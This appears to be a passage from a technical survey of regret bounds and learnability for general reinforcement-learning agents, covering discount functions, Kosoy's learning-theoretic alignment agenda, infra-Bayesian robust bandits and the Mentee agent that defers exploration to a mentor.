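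The proof also works for weak asymptotic optimality under geometric discounting, because all the weights after the first equal 1 and so only the average of the gaps matters. BayesExp therefore has sublinear regret in recoverable environments too.

A second corollary concerns an agent that knows μ and follows π*. Its gap is always 0, so its regret is sublinear if μ is recoverable. This isn't obvious, because π* maximises discounted reward and regret ignores discounting. Without recoverability, the agent's regret can grow linearly. Suppose it chooses at step 1 between a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by 0 forever, and a reward of 1/2 forever. With γ = 0.9, the first option has a value of 0.65 and the second 0.5. The agent takes the first and receives a total reward of 10, so its regret is m/2 − 10 from step 20 on.

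### Why geometric discounting is a poor fit

Many environments without traps still do not meet the definition under geometric discounting. A partially observable Markov decision process has a hidden state. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the next state determines the probabilities of the agent's next observation and reward. The process is weakly communicating if, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in a finite expected number of steps. No mistake is permanent in a weakly communicating process with finitely many states.

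Suppose an agent starts in a room that gives a reward of 1/2 per step, and a better room that gives 1 per step is ten unrewarded steps away. The agent can move freely between the rooms. Leaving one step later gains an extra 1/2 now and loses a reward of 1 ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward has only 35% of the weight, so the agent always prefers to wait. It knows about the better room but never leaves, and after a million steps its regret is 499,990.

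This environment is not recoverable with γ = 0.9. An agent that had walked to the better room would have an optimal value of 1, while one that had followed π* would have 1/2. The absolute value in the definition also rules out cases like this one, where π* leads to the worse position.

With a fixed horizon, a ten-step setback takes away the same share of the remaining value however old the agent is, so the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery. Leike and colleagues suggest the discount function γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t instead. The total weight it leaves after time t is about 2e^(−√t), and its horizon grows in proportion to √t, so the horizon shrinks relative to the agent's age.

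With this discount function, the agent leaves the first room at step 61, the first step at which a reward ten steps later has more than half the weight of an immediate one. Its regret is 30, however long it runs. Being ten steps away from the better room reduces the agent's value by 4.9% at step 10,000 and by 0.5% at step 1,000,000. More generally, every weakly communicating process with finitely many hidden states is recoverable if the horizon grows without limit. The guarantee for Thompson sampling covers such horizons, but the one for Inq does not.

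### Irregular weights and long horizons

The conditions on the discount function ensure that every step has enough weight for regret to affect the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value. If every odd step had weight 0, an agent in a bandit could pull the worst arm at all of those steps and still have a gap of 0.

Positive weights that rise and fall can also make a discounting agent lose average reward. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) considers the weights [2 + cos(π√(2k))]/k², which change more and more smoothly but in longer and longer waves. Suppose that for each wave, an agent can choose either a reward of 0.6 at every step, or a reward of 1 during the half with higher weights and 0 during the other half. In the long run, the higher half carries a share of 1/2 + 1/(2π) of the wave's total weight, so the second option has a discounted value of about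 0.66. A discounting agent therefore chooses the second option and earns an average of 1/2 per step, 0.1 less than the first option would give.

The condition on the horizon is less clear-cut. Leike and colleagues warn that if the horizon grows in proportion to age, an agent might infinitely often explore for a constant fraction of its horizon, and so lose a constant share of all reward so far. The bandit policy with random blocks of doubling length does this. After a bad block, it has wasted more than half of its time steps so far. But bad blocks become less likely over time, and the theorem concerns expected regret, which is still sublinear for this policy.

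The theorem seems to hold for linearly growing horizons too. The lemma that turns discounted values into sums is based on a proof by Hutter, who showed that if the discounted value converges and the horizon grows at most linearly, the average reward converges to the same number. The argument also works for regret if the rival switches to π* after step m, which doesn't change its first m rewards. The correction for later rewards is then a vanishing fraction of the horizon instead of a whole horizon.

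The theorem fails when the horizon grows faster than linearly. With weights 1/(k ln²k), the remaining weight at step k is about 1/ln k, and half of it lies beyond step k². Consider a bandit with one arm that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives 0. An agent usually pulls the first arm, but it pulls the second from step s to step 2s, for s equal to 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ and so on, squaring each time. These runs cover 7%, 3.6% and 1.8% of the weight remaining when they start, so the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to 0 and the agent is strongly optimal. Yet by the end of each run, it has missed at least half the reward it could have earned.

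### Low regret without optimality in mean

The converse of the theorem is false. Leike shows this with the timetable policy from the first section, which pulls the worse arm of a bandit at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret grows only logarithmically, but the policy is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean.

### How fast does regret fall?

An o(m) bound does not determine how soon the average loss becomes small. Much more is known about this for narrower classes of environments. In the table, the diameter D of a Markov decision process is the expected number of steps the best policy needs to get between the two most distant states.

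| Class of environments | Worst-case regret after m steps |
|---|---|
| Bandits with K arms | at least of order √(Km) |
| Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and diameter D | at least of order √(DSAm) |
| Environments that one of countably many known summaries of the history turns into a weakly communicating Markov decision process | at most of order m^(2/3), up to logarithms |
| All recoverable computable environments | no common sublinear bound |

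With 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 5, the bound in the second row is 10√m, ignoring constants. That is 1% of the number of steps after a million steps and 0.1% after 100 million. Existing algorithms come close to this bound. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) gives √(DSANm) · log m as the best bound for an algorithm that can be run in practice, where N is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action.

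For a single fixed process, the regret may grow only like log m. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies lower bounds of this kind. They require that the agent do well throughout the class, since an agent designed for one process could have no regret there.

A family of code locks shows why the last class has no common bound. Each lock has a secret code of L binary digits. The agent enters one digit per step and receives a reward of 1/2 per step until its last L digits match the code, then 1 per step forever. With a growing horizon, every lock is recoverable, because the agent can enter the code at any time. But a 40-digit lock has about a trillion possible codes, and the agent tries fewer than a million of them in a million steps. Averaged over all 40-digit locks, its chance of opening the lock in that time is less than one in a million, so its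 expected regret is about 500,000. A long enough code has the same effect for any number of steps. A Thompson sampler still has sublinear regret in each lock separately.

Learning to predict involves far less loss than learning to act. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a bound on a universal predictor's total expected loss, which depends on the complexity of the process generating the data. A Bayesian predictor that starts with weight 2^(−40) on the true process loses at most 40 bits more over its lifetime than one that knew the process from the start. An agent facing a 40-digit binary lock, however, needs hundreds of billions of actions on average to find the code, because each failure rules out only one possibility.

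#### Finite-time guarantees that remain possible

If the class has only N environments, an agent can have a finite-time guarantee even when the environments depend arbitrarily on the history. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, construct an agent called MERL that looks for the two remaining environments whose predicted values for some candidate policy differ most. If the difference is large enough, MERL follows that policy for a horizon and compares the reward with both predictions. It drops an environment once its prediction errors add up to more than chance would explain. When no large difference remains, MERL follows an optimal policy for any one of the remaining environments.

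With high probability, MERL's gap exceeds ε at no more than about

N/(ε²(1−γ)³)

steps, times constants and logarithms. Values here are not rescaled, so with γ = 0.9 they go up to 10. For 1,000 environments and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 million steps, and the constants in the proof make the actual bound far larger. Apart from logarithms, no agent can improve on the formula for every class of N environments. The result extends to compact classes, with N replaced by the number of environments needed to approximate the whole class, but Lattimore and colleagues show that no uniform bound exists for all computable environments.

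MERL's guarantee holds without a recoverability assumption because it bounds the number of steps with a large gap, not the reward lost. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some artificial environment classes, an agent minimises this count by going straight into a trap, where it can never be suboptimal again. They regard this as a failure of the criterion.

More recent guarantees also depend on restrictions or a different benchmark. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* lets rewards depend on the history only through a finite machine that tracks the agent's progress. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) allows the environment to respond to the whole history, but each model limits the probabilities of its responses. The benchmark is the highest expected reward that a model guarantees in the worst case. If an arm's chance of paying out can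 vary between 0.4 and 0.9 depending on the history, the arm guarantees only 0.4 per pull, so an agent that earns this much can have low regret even if a better-informed agent could have earned 0.9. Kim and Lee's 2026 result for AIQI keeps the stricter benchmark of the best policy for the true environment, but it doesn't establish how long AIQI takes to get close.

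## Regret and learnability in learning-theoretic alignment

No agent has low regret in every environment, so a theory that guarantees low regret must specify which environments it covers. This question is central to the learning-theoretic agenda that Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, published in 2018 and updated in 2023. The agenda is a plan for solving AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Kosoy thinks a solution needs a mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

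### Why the agenda asks for regret bounds

Kosoy wants proofs mainly because people may get only one chance with a very capable AI, so they can't count on correcting a design after it fails. A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses because it didn't know its environment from the start. If the reward reflects what people want, the bound is also, to some extent, a guarantee of alignment.

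Kosoy also wants a regret bound to serve as a definition of intelligence, by which she means the ability to make choices that effectively promote one's goals in an environment one doesn't fully know. No agent has low regret in every computable environment, so the definition can't require that. For example, if one of two actions leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, an agent that doesn't know which is which can do no better than guess. Kosoy concludes that a theory of intelligence must assume something about the environment, and that finding the right assumption is an open problem.

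The agenda takes AIXI as its starting point, and Kosoy draws on some of the work about it, including Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, the use of reflective oracles for agents that model one another, and Leike's regret bounds for general environments, which she notes exclude geometric discounting. Her argument about traps needs only the example with two environments, though Orseau's theorem and the dogmatic priors fit her view that Bayes-optimality guarantees little in any particular environment. Cohen and colleagues' theorem that an optimal agent must try everything also fits, but it came out two years after the first version of the agenda.

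### What it means to learn a class

Kosoy keeps geometric discounting but lets the discount factor γ approach 1. For each γ, write

Reg_γ(π, μ) = V_μ^∗ − V_μ^π,

where both values are those at the first step, before anything has happened. This is the normalised regret, and it lies between 0 and 1. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that Reg_γ(π_γ, μ) tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, for every μ in the class. Kosoy calls such a family a metapolicy. The designer may use a different policy for each γ, but all of them have to work without knowing μ.

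Asymptotic optimality instead fixes γ and takes time to infinity. It compares the agent with the policy that is best from the agent's current history onward, so earlier losses do not count. Normalised regret counts every loss, but any fixed number of early losses matters less as γ approaches 1. An agent that gets no reward for the first 1,000 steps loses 63% of the total weight if γ = 0.999 but only 1% if γ = 0.99999, whereas an agent that falls into a trap at step 1 loses everything for every γ.

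For any policy and any γ, the normalised regrets in environments A and B add up to 1, so they can't both tend to 0. The class with the two opposite actions is therefore not learnable, even though every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments.

The earlier example with the safe arm shows the opposite. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent always takes the safe reward of 1/2 and never tries the second arm. With any γ above about 0.947, it tries that arm at the first step, because a 5% chance of doubling all later rewards outweighs the likely loss of one reward. Its regret is then 0 if the arm is good and (1 − γ)/2 if the arm is bad, which is 0.005 for γ = 0.99. So the family of Bayes-optimal agents learns this class, even though the agent with γ = 0.9 never finds out whether the second arm is good, however long it runs.

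Letting γ approach 1 also removes the difficulty with the two rooms in the previous section, where a room with reward 1 was ten unrewarded steps away from one with reward 1/2. An agent with γ = 0.9 always prefers to leave the lower-reward room later, but one with γ above about 0.933 leaves at once. Leike and colleagues got a similar effect with a discount function that makes an agent more far-sighted as it ages. Kosoy's definition instead gives each agent a fixed horizon and compares agents with longer and longer horizons.

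The definition describes only a limit, but a real agent has one particular horizon. Kosoy compares this approach to the study of algorithms, which usually starts with how the running time grows and turns to inputs of a given size later. She says the concept of a trap becomes fuzzy for a fixed γ, because a trap is then any action that loses a substantial fraction of the value.

### Bayes-optimal agents learn every learnable class

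Suppose M is a countable class and the agent gives each environment ν in it a prior weight w(ν) above 0, with the weights adding up to 1. The Bayesian regret of a policy π is its average regret under the prior,

BR_γ(π) = Σ w(ν) · Reg_γ(π, ν) = Σ w(ν) V_ν^∗ − Σ w(ν) V_ν^π.

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is the value of π in the Bayesian mixture. The policy with the highest value in the mixture therefore has the lowest Bayesian regret. We call this Bayes-optimal policy B_γ.

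Now suppose that some family π_γ learns the class. For any environment μ in M,

w(μ) · Reg_γ(B_γ, μ) ≤ BR_γ(B_γ) ≤ BR_γ(π_γ).

The first inequality holds because the left-hand side is one term of a sum with no negative terms. The second holds because B_γ has the lowest Bayesian regret.

It remains to show that BR_γ(π_γ) tends to 0. Choose finitely many environments that hold 99% of the prior weight. The regret of π_γ tends to 0 in each of them, so their contribution does too. The other environments contribute at most 0.01, because regret never exceeds 1. The same works with 99.9% or any other share below 100%, so the whole sum tends to 0. Dividing by w(μ) gives

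Reg_γ(B_γ, μ) ≤ BR_γ(π_γ)/w(μ) → 0.

If a class of environments is learnable at all, Bayes-optimal agents learn it under any prior that gives each environment in the class a positive weight. Kosoy calls this the universality property of Bayes-optimality.

The inequalities are nearly the same as those in the proof of Hutter's self-optimising theorem. But that theorem requires good policies along the agent's own histories, a condition that often fails because the agent stops exploring. This problem can't arise at the first step, because every policy has the same empty history.

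Dogmatic priors are consistent with the result. A class is not learnable if it contains both an environment that gives reward 0 forever after any deviation from a given policy and environments where deviating pays off, because the agent would have to deviate to find out which kind it is in. In a learnable class, a bad prior can only delay the agent. If the prior weight of the true environment is one in a million instead of one in ten, the bound on the agent's regret is 100,000 times larger for the same γ, but it still tends to 0 as γ tends to 1.

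### The delayed-payoff class

The class that Cohen and colleagues used to show how AIXI fails is a good test of this result. In every environment in the class, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment ν_i, action 1 gives 0 before step i and 1 from then on, while in ν_∞ it always gives 0. The figures below are calculated from the definition of the class, using the same prior as before, and are not published results.

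After a failed test at step s, the probability that action 1 will ever pay is 1/(s+3). A further test can be worth its cost only if the probability of success is above (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/11 for γ = 0.9, 1/101 for γ = 0.99 and 1/1,001 for γ = 0.999. The agent therefore stops testing for good if a test fails after step

s = 1/(1 − γ) − 2,

which is 8, 98 or 998 for these three values. If the latest failure came before this step, the agent always tests again. By waiting long enough, it can bring the probability that the payoff has already begun as close to 1/(s+3) as it likes, and so above the threshold.

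An agent with γ = 0.999 therefore finds every payoff that begins by step 998. It may miss later ones, but for any given environment ν_i, every agent with a long enough horizon finds the payoff.

To apply the theorem, we also need an agent that learns the class, such as the one that tests at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In ν_107, this agent makes seven failed tests, which lose 1/2 each. The payoff begins at step 107, but the next test comes at step 128, so the agent loses another 1/2 on each of the 21 steps in between. Its total loss is at most 14 units of reward however long it runs, so its normalised regret is at most 14(1 − γ), or 0.014 for γ = 0.999. In ν_∞ it never stops testing, but its tests become so rare that its regret falls from 0.151 to 0.032 and 0.0048 for the three discount factors. The class is therefore learnable, and the Bayes-optimal agents learn it.

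| γ | The Bayes-optimal agent tests again after a failure before step | Bayesian regret of testing at powers of two | Resulting limit on the Bayes-optimal agent's regret in ν_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.109 | 0.218 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| 0.999 | 998 | 0.0032 | 0.0064 |

The last column is twice the one before it because ν_∞ has a prior weight of 1/2. For ν_107, whose weight is 1/23,544, the same bound is uninformative at γ = 0.999, because it is about 75 and regret never exceeds 1. It drops below 0.1 only when 1 − γ is a little below one millionth. The agent does much better than the bound suggests, since it already finds this payoff at γ = 0.999.

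The agent with γ = 0.9 fares very differently under the two criteria. In ν_107 it stops testing just before the payoff begins, so its gap stays at 1/2 and it fails every version of asymptotic optimality. But discounted from the first step, all rewards from step 107 on have a total weight of only 0.000013, so missing the payoff adds about six millionths to its regret. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether one cares about the agent's prospects at the start or at every later time.

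### Which classes are learnable

Learnability is a property of a class of environments. A class with one member is always learnable, because the designer can use the best policy for that environment. In a discussion of the agenda, one critic objected that Kosoy's approach would rule out any world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics, because some states in such a world are impossible to return to. Kosoy replied that a trap is an action that loses long-term value compared with the best action. If every course of action ends in the heat death of the universe, no action is a trap in this respect.

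Whether there is a trap also depends on whether the uncertainty lies within one environment or between hypotheses. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which of the two actions leads to reward 1 forever. Then there is only one environment, every policy has value 1/2 in it, and the regret is 0. If A and B are instead equally weighted hypotheses, every policy has a Bayesian regret of 1/2. The agent's expected reward is the same in both cases. Kosoy says that the uncertainty belongs to the world in the first case and to the agent's knowledge in the second, and that an agent could hope to remove only the second kind by learning.

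The results of the previous section supply a large learnable class. The normalised value of a stream of rewards is a weighted average of its plain averages,

V = Σ (1 − γ)² m γ^(m−1) · (r_1 + … + r_m)/m,

with the sum running over m = 1, 2, 3, … As γ grows, the weight moves to larger m. With γ = 0.999, the averages over fewer than 100 steps have less than 0.5% of it. If a policy's regret over m steps is a vanishing share of m, its normalised regret must therefore tend to 0 as well. So a single policy with sublinear regret in every environment of a class learns that class.

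Thompson sampling is such a policy for any countable class of recoverable environments, provided it plans with a suitable discount function, such as e^(−√t)/√t. One such class contains all weakly communicating processes with finitely many hidden states and computable probabilities. By the theorem above, the Bayes-optimal agents with geometric discounting also learn this class, though an agent with a fixed γ may still get stuck in one of its environments.

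Even a learnable class may take extremely long to learn. Kosoy uses a password game, similar to the code locks of the previous section, to show that a regret bound cannot grow only polynomially with the length of the environment's description and with its diameter, the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. Each extra binary digit in the password adds about one bit to the description and one step to the diameter, but doubles the number of passwords the agent may have to try. She suggests separating the structured part of a description from the random part, such as the password. One could then look for a bound that grows polynomially with the structured part and exponentially only with the random part.

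### Do people avoid traps by learning?

If traps make the class of all environments unlearnable, then human survival in a world that contains them needs an explanation. In 2018, Kosoy hypothesized that humanity lives in a fairly favourable environment, where it is hard for one person or a small group to do something that ruins everyone, and many people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. Human history would then roughly resemble reinforcement learning in which each life is one episode. She adds that this hypothesis gives reason for pessimism about humanity's chances with AI.

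The critic answered that people avoid traps by thinking, not just by learning. Humanity restricted CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because of scientific knowledge that nobody is born with and nobody could work out alone in a lifetime. People also reasoned about deterrence without starting nuclear wars to test their theories. The critic said that principles of thinking may come from learning, but that they generalise better than learning theory can prove.

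Part of this disagreement is about the word "learning". Kosoy uses it to mean only that the agent doesn't know the true environment at first, which allows for any amount of thinking. A Thompson sampler doesn't need to try an action that is bad under all its remaining hypotheses. She wants to describe mathematically a world where an agent can learn enough to recognise each trap before reaching it. She sketches a sequence of increasingly powerful learners, in which the first rarely falls into traps, its observations are enough to keep the second fairly safe, and so on.

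The critic's reply is harder to answer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war would do more good than harm, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. A Thompson sampler would start one in 5% of its draws. Kosoy responded that the agent would presumably discard this hypothesis, because its initial policy would lose value quickly if the hypothesis were true. She proposed a prior that gives less weight to environments in which the agent would have high regret. The critic called this a hack because it assumes, without justification, that the world is generally favorable to the agent.

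The objection seems right as far as it goes. An agent's inability to do well in an environment is no evidence that it isn't in that environment. The critic suggested looking for reasons in physics instead. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, most local actions have local effects that fade, and small things often behave like large ones, so one can experiment on a small scale. Kosoy found these principles reasonable, and thought several of them amounted to saying that mistakes are effectively reversible as long as nobody pushes the world too hard in one direction, which a powerful AI might well do.

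### Regret bounds or Bayes-optimality

The critic proposed giving up on optimality in a broad class of environments. Instead, the critic favoured building an agent more like AIXI, with a well-chosen prior, and accepting that it would do well only on average under that prior. The critic thought asymptotic optimality suits limited optimisation problems but not decisions that steer a whole civilisation.

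One of Kosoy's two reasons for keeping regret bounds is that exact Bayes-optimality is computationally intractable even when the agent has only a few hypotheses, each a small Markov decision process. In such classes without traps, Thompson sampling comes close to Bayes-optimal performance as γ approaches 1, and it only has to solve one hypothesis at a time. With traps, she knew of no general method for coming close, although she had no proof that none exists.

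Her other reason is that intelligence works in this particular world, and a guarantee about averages doesn't explain why. An agent whose simple prior includes the hypothesis that lifting its left arm will send it to hell may never lift that arm, and so never learn otherwise. She calls this "Bayesian paranoia", and it closely resembles what a dogmatic prior does to AIXI. The critic replied that evolution selects, from many priors, those that suit the world, so it is no coincidence that people have a good one, but conceded that Bayesian theory alone can't explain why any simple prior does well in our universe.

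The theorem about Bayes-optimal agents narrows the disagreement, because in a learnable class these agents also have vanishing regret. A designer has to choose between Bayes-optimality and vanishing regret only when the class contains traps. In that case no regret bound is possible, and a Bayes-optimal agent's safety depends on its prior. The 2023 version of the agenda addresses this case more directly and includes several ideas for approximating Bayes-optimal behaviour. Kosoy also proposes letting the agent consult an advisor who already knows the dangers.

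### When every hypothesis is wrong

The theorem involves dividing by the prior weight of the true environment, so it is useless if that weight is 0. Learning theorists call the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly true realizability, and Kosoy thinks it normally fails. An agent must be able to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. The universe contains the agent and other agents like it, so it must be more complex.

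The usual alternative is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and requires the learner to do about as well as the best policy on a given list. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain why this hasn't solved the problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. In bandits, the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, which is too large to be useful when the list is very long. In reinforcement learning, agnostic learning usually isn't possible with any reasonable amount of data. They also consider the grain of truth problem still open, despite the progress with reflective oracles.

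Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe the environment only in part. One hypothesis might be that arm 1 gives a reward of 1 at every odd step, with no claim about the even steps. This hypothesis holds in a huge number of environments, including some uncomputable ones. An agent that accepts it can pull arm 1 at the odd steps and be sure of a little over half the maximum value.

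Formally, a hypothesis Θ is a convex set of environments, which means that it contains every probabilistic mixture of its members. The value of a policy under Θ is the lowest value it has in any member,

V_Θ^π = min over μ in Θ of V_μ^π.

The regret under Θ is the highest value that any policy can guarantee across the environments in Θ, minus the value that the agent's policy guarantees. If the true environment is in Θ, an agent with low regret gets at least nearly as much as the best guaranteed value.

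The proof for Bayes-optimal agents also works here. The agent gives each hypothesis a weight and picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of guaranteed values. Regret cannot be negative under any hypothesis, so the weight of the true hypothesis times the agent's regret under it is at most the weighted average regret of any learner.

Traps still make a class with one hypothesis for A and another for B unlearnable, because the agent has to learn which is true. But an agent could instead have a single hypothesis that contains A, B and all their mixtures. Going left with probability p then guarantees the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the best guarantee is 1/2, which tossing a fair coin achieves with no regret. The agent is as likely as before to end up in the trap, and the regret is 0 only because the benchmark is lower.

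### From the Ellsberg urns to traffic lights

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies this approach to bandits and introduces it with a classic puzzle about two urns. Urn I contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn II contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on either colour less if the ball comes from urn II. No single probability of drawing red from urn II can explain this, because the expected values of the two bets on that urn would add up to $100, so they couldn't both be below $50. A range of probabilities can explain it. If the chance of red lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet on urn II has an expected value of at least $40, compared with $50 for urn I. A closed, convex set of probability distributions like this one is called a credal set.

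In an imprecise bandit, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. In each round, the agent pulls an arm, and an adversary then picks any distribution from that arm's set. The adversary's choice can depend on the whole past. The agent tries to learn the credal sets well enough to choose an arm with a good guarantee.

Kosoy's example is a system that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood take one road to the beach or another to the cinema, and each road crosses a third road at its own set of lights. The average total number of trips is an unknown constant, but the split between the two destinations can change arbitrarily from day to day and may depend on the lights. An ordinary bandit algorithm assumes that a given setting always has the same average result, which is false here. Algorithms for adversarial bandits drop that assumption, but they require either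 a limited number of arms or a result that varies smoothly with the setting.

Suppose each light has a cycle of 60 seconds. By the formula in the example, if the lights are red for 30 seconds on both the beach road and the cinema road, the residents wait an average of 7.5 seconds wherever they go. With 20 seconds of red on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road, the averages are 3.3 and 13.3 seconds. If everyone goes to the cinema, the unequal setting is much worse, so the equal setting has the better guarantee. The system has to learn how much traffic there is in total, on these roads and on the one that crosses them, but it doesn't have to predict where people will go. Its regret over N days grows in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors.

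This benchmark is weaker, however, because regret compares the agent with the best guarantee, not with the setting that would have been best for the trips people actually made. If everyone went to the beach every day, an agent that kept the equal setting could have no regret even though the residents waited more than twice as long as necessary. Kosoy thinks this work matters mainly because it adds confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach.

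### A regret bound with its terms explained

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by Alexander Appel and Kosoy, extended the theory from bandits to a general framework that includes reinforcement learning with finitely many states. Its upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which problems allow regret that grows as the number of rounds raised to some power below 1. The framework leaves open how much computation a learner needs, a question Kosoy and Pathak address for what they now call robust bandits.

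In their version, the arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, which may have many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome of an arm must satisfy. The adversary can choose any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies them. If V* is the best guaranteed reward per round under the true hypothesis, the regret over T rounds is

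R_T = T · V* − E[r_1 + … + r_T].

It can be negative when the adversary is kinder than it has to be. Their main result is an algorithm with

R_T ≤ C · √T,

up to logarithmic factors, for every true hypothesis. The running time is polynomial in T and in the size of the problem's description. The factor C is polynomial in

- the dimensions of the arms, the outcomes and the equations,
- the range of the rewards, which is the difference between the highest and the lowest possible reward, and
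- 1/S, where S is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how clearly the solutions of the equations cut through the ball of outcomes.

A small S makes learning hard because a small change in the equations can then greatly change which outcomes are allowed. Suppose the outcomes form a disc with radius 1 and the equations allow the points on a straight line. If the line passes through the centre, moving it by 0.001 hardly changes the part inside the disc. If it passes at a distance of 0.999 from the centre, that part extends about 0.045 to either side of its midpoint, and moving the line outwards by 0.001 shrinks it to a single point. A small error in the learned equations could then cause a much larger error in the guaranteed reward.

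The algorithm keeps a record of the arms it has played and their average outcomes. From this record, it calculates a penalty p(x, y), which is large if the arm x and the average outcome y don't resemble anything seen so far. It gives each arm the score

min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) ],

where λ is a constant. Without the second term, this would be the worst reward imaginable for the arm. The penalty makes the algorithm discount bad outcomes for which it has no evidence, so it is optimistic about unfamiliar arms.

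It plays the arm with the highest score again and again and watches the average outcome. Once the penalty for this average, multiplied by the number of plays, reaches 1, the algorithm adds the average to its record and chooses a new arm. Each of these blocks adds so much to the record that only about log T of them can occur. A block costs at most about λ, plus 1/λ for each round in it, so the total regret is about

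λ · log T + T/λ.

Choosing λ = √T balances the two terms, apart from the logarithm. With a million rounds and 20 blocks, λ is 1,000, the first term would be 20,000 and the second 1,000, so the average loss would be about 0.02 per round. With 100 million rounds and 27 blocks, it would be below 0.003. These figures leave out the factor C, which may be large.

No algorithm can improve on √T regret by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require that much. A simpler algorithm with blocks of fixed length has regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the weaker bound mostly by themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T when they gave it their notes.

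The efficient algorithm depends heavily on the shapes formed by the outcomes and the arms. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so it has no known polynomial-time algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A simplex is the natural shape when there are finitely many possible outcomes, each with a probability. The problem is also NP-hard when the arms form a general polytope. In these cases, even finding the best arm under a known hypothesis is hard. In some other problems, that step is easy but learning is still hard.

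The more important restriction for traps is that a bandit has no memory. The adversary may remember everything, but the true credal set of each arm never changes, so no choice can lower the guarantee available in later rounds. These bounds weaken the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly true, but they still cover only problems in which the agent can recover from every mistake.

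## Escaping traps with a mentor or advisor

An agent on its own can't tell which of two untried actions leads to a trap. A person or another system may be able to identify the trap, so an agent that can ask for help doesn't have to find out by trying. A theory of such agents must specify when they should ask, how much reward they can then guarantee, and how reliable the helper must be.

### Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor

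Cohen and colleagues also propose a safer agent, Mentee, in the paper that shows why asymptotically optimal agents must try everything. Most of the time, Mentee maximises value in its Bayesian mixture over all computable environments, as AIXI does. When it explores, a mentor picks the action. The mentor follows a fixed policy that may be far from optimal.

Mentee starts with a prior over the policies the mentor might have, and it updates this prior only when it sees the mentor act. It can therefore estimate how much it would learn, about both the environment and the mentor, by deferring for m steps in a row. Its probability of deferring at step t is

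β(h_t) = Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · G_{m,k} },

where the sum runs over every length m and over k = 0, 1, …, m−1. G_{m,k} is the information that Mentee, k steps ago, expected to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant. If η = 1 and a single mentored step has an expected gain of 0.2 nats, the term for m = 1 adds ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 to the probability. The formula adapts Inq's rule, but Inq follows the most informative plan it can find, while Mentee does whatever the mentor does.

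Cohen and colleagues prove two results, assuming that the horizon is bounded, that both priors have finite entropy, and that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers:

- With probability 1, the probability of deferring tends to 0.
- With probability 1, the value of Mentee's policy is in the limit at least as high as the value of the mentor's policy from the same history.

An agent that always deferred would also match its mentor, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never do better.

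Because the total information to be gained is limited, the expected gain tends to 0, as in the proof for Inq. Mentee's predictions of what would happen under the mentor's policy and under its own therefore become accurate. Suppose both value estimates are within 0.01 of the truth and the mentor's policy is worth 0.70. Mentee then estimates the mentor's policy at 0.69 or more and chooses a plan with an estimate at least as high, so the plan's true value is at least 0.68. The horizon has to be bounded for the same reason as in Inq's theorem.

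The comparison starts from the history that Mentee has reached, so it ignores earlier disasters, just as asymptotic optimality does. In environments A and B, a single choice between left and right decides all future rewards. At the first step there has been no earlier mentoring, so only the terms with k = 0 contribute, and the probability of deferring is at most about 0.64. Mentee therefore makes the choice itself more than a third of the time, and in one of the two environments its choice is wrong. After the wrong choice, the mentor could earn nothing either, so both results still hold. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only safe exploration, and that Mentee may still destroy itself while exploiting what it believes.

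### Mentee in a grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on the 10×10 grid with permanent traps. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee considered all 15^100 policies that choose at random from some non-empty subset of the four directions on each tile, but it could update its beliefs about each tile separately. The planner used the same settings as in the earlier maze tests, except that it took 1,200 samples instead of 600.

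Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and the three other agents. It deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Its probability of deferring fell slowly, and when the mentor led it away from a dispenser, its planner was slow to bring it back.

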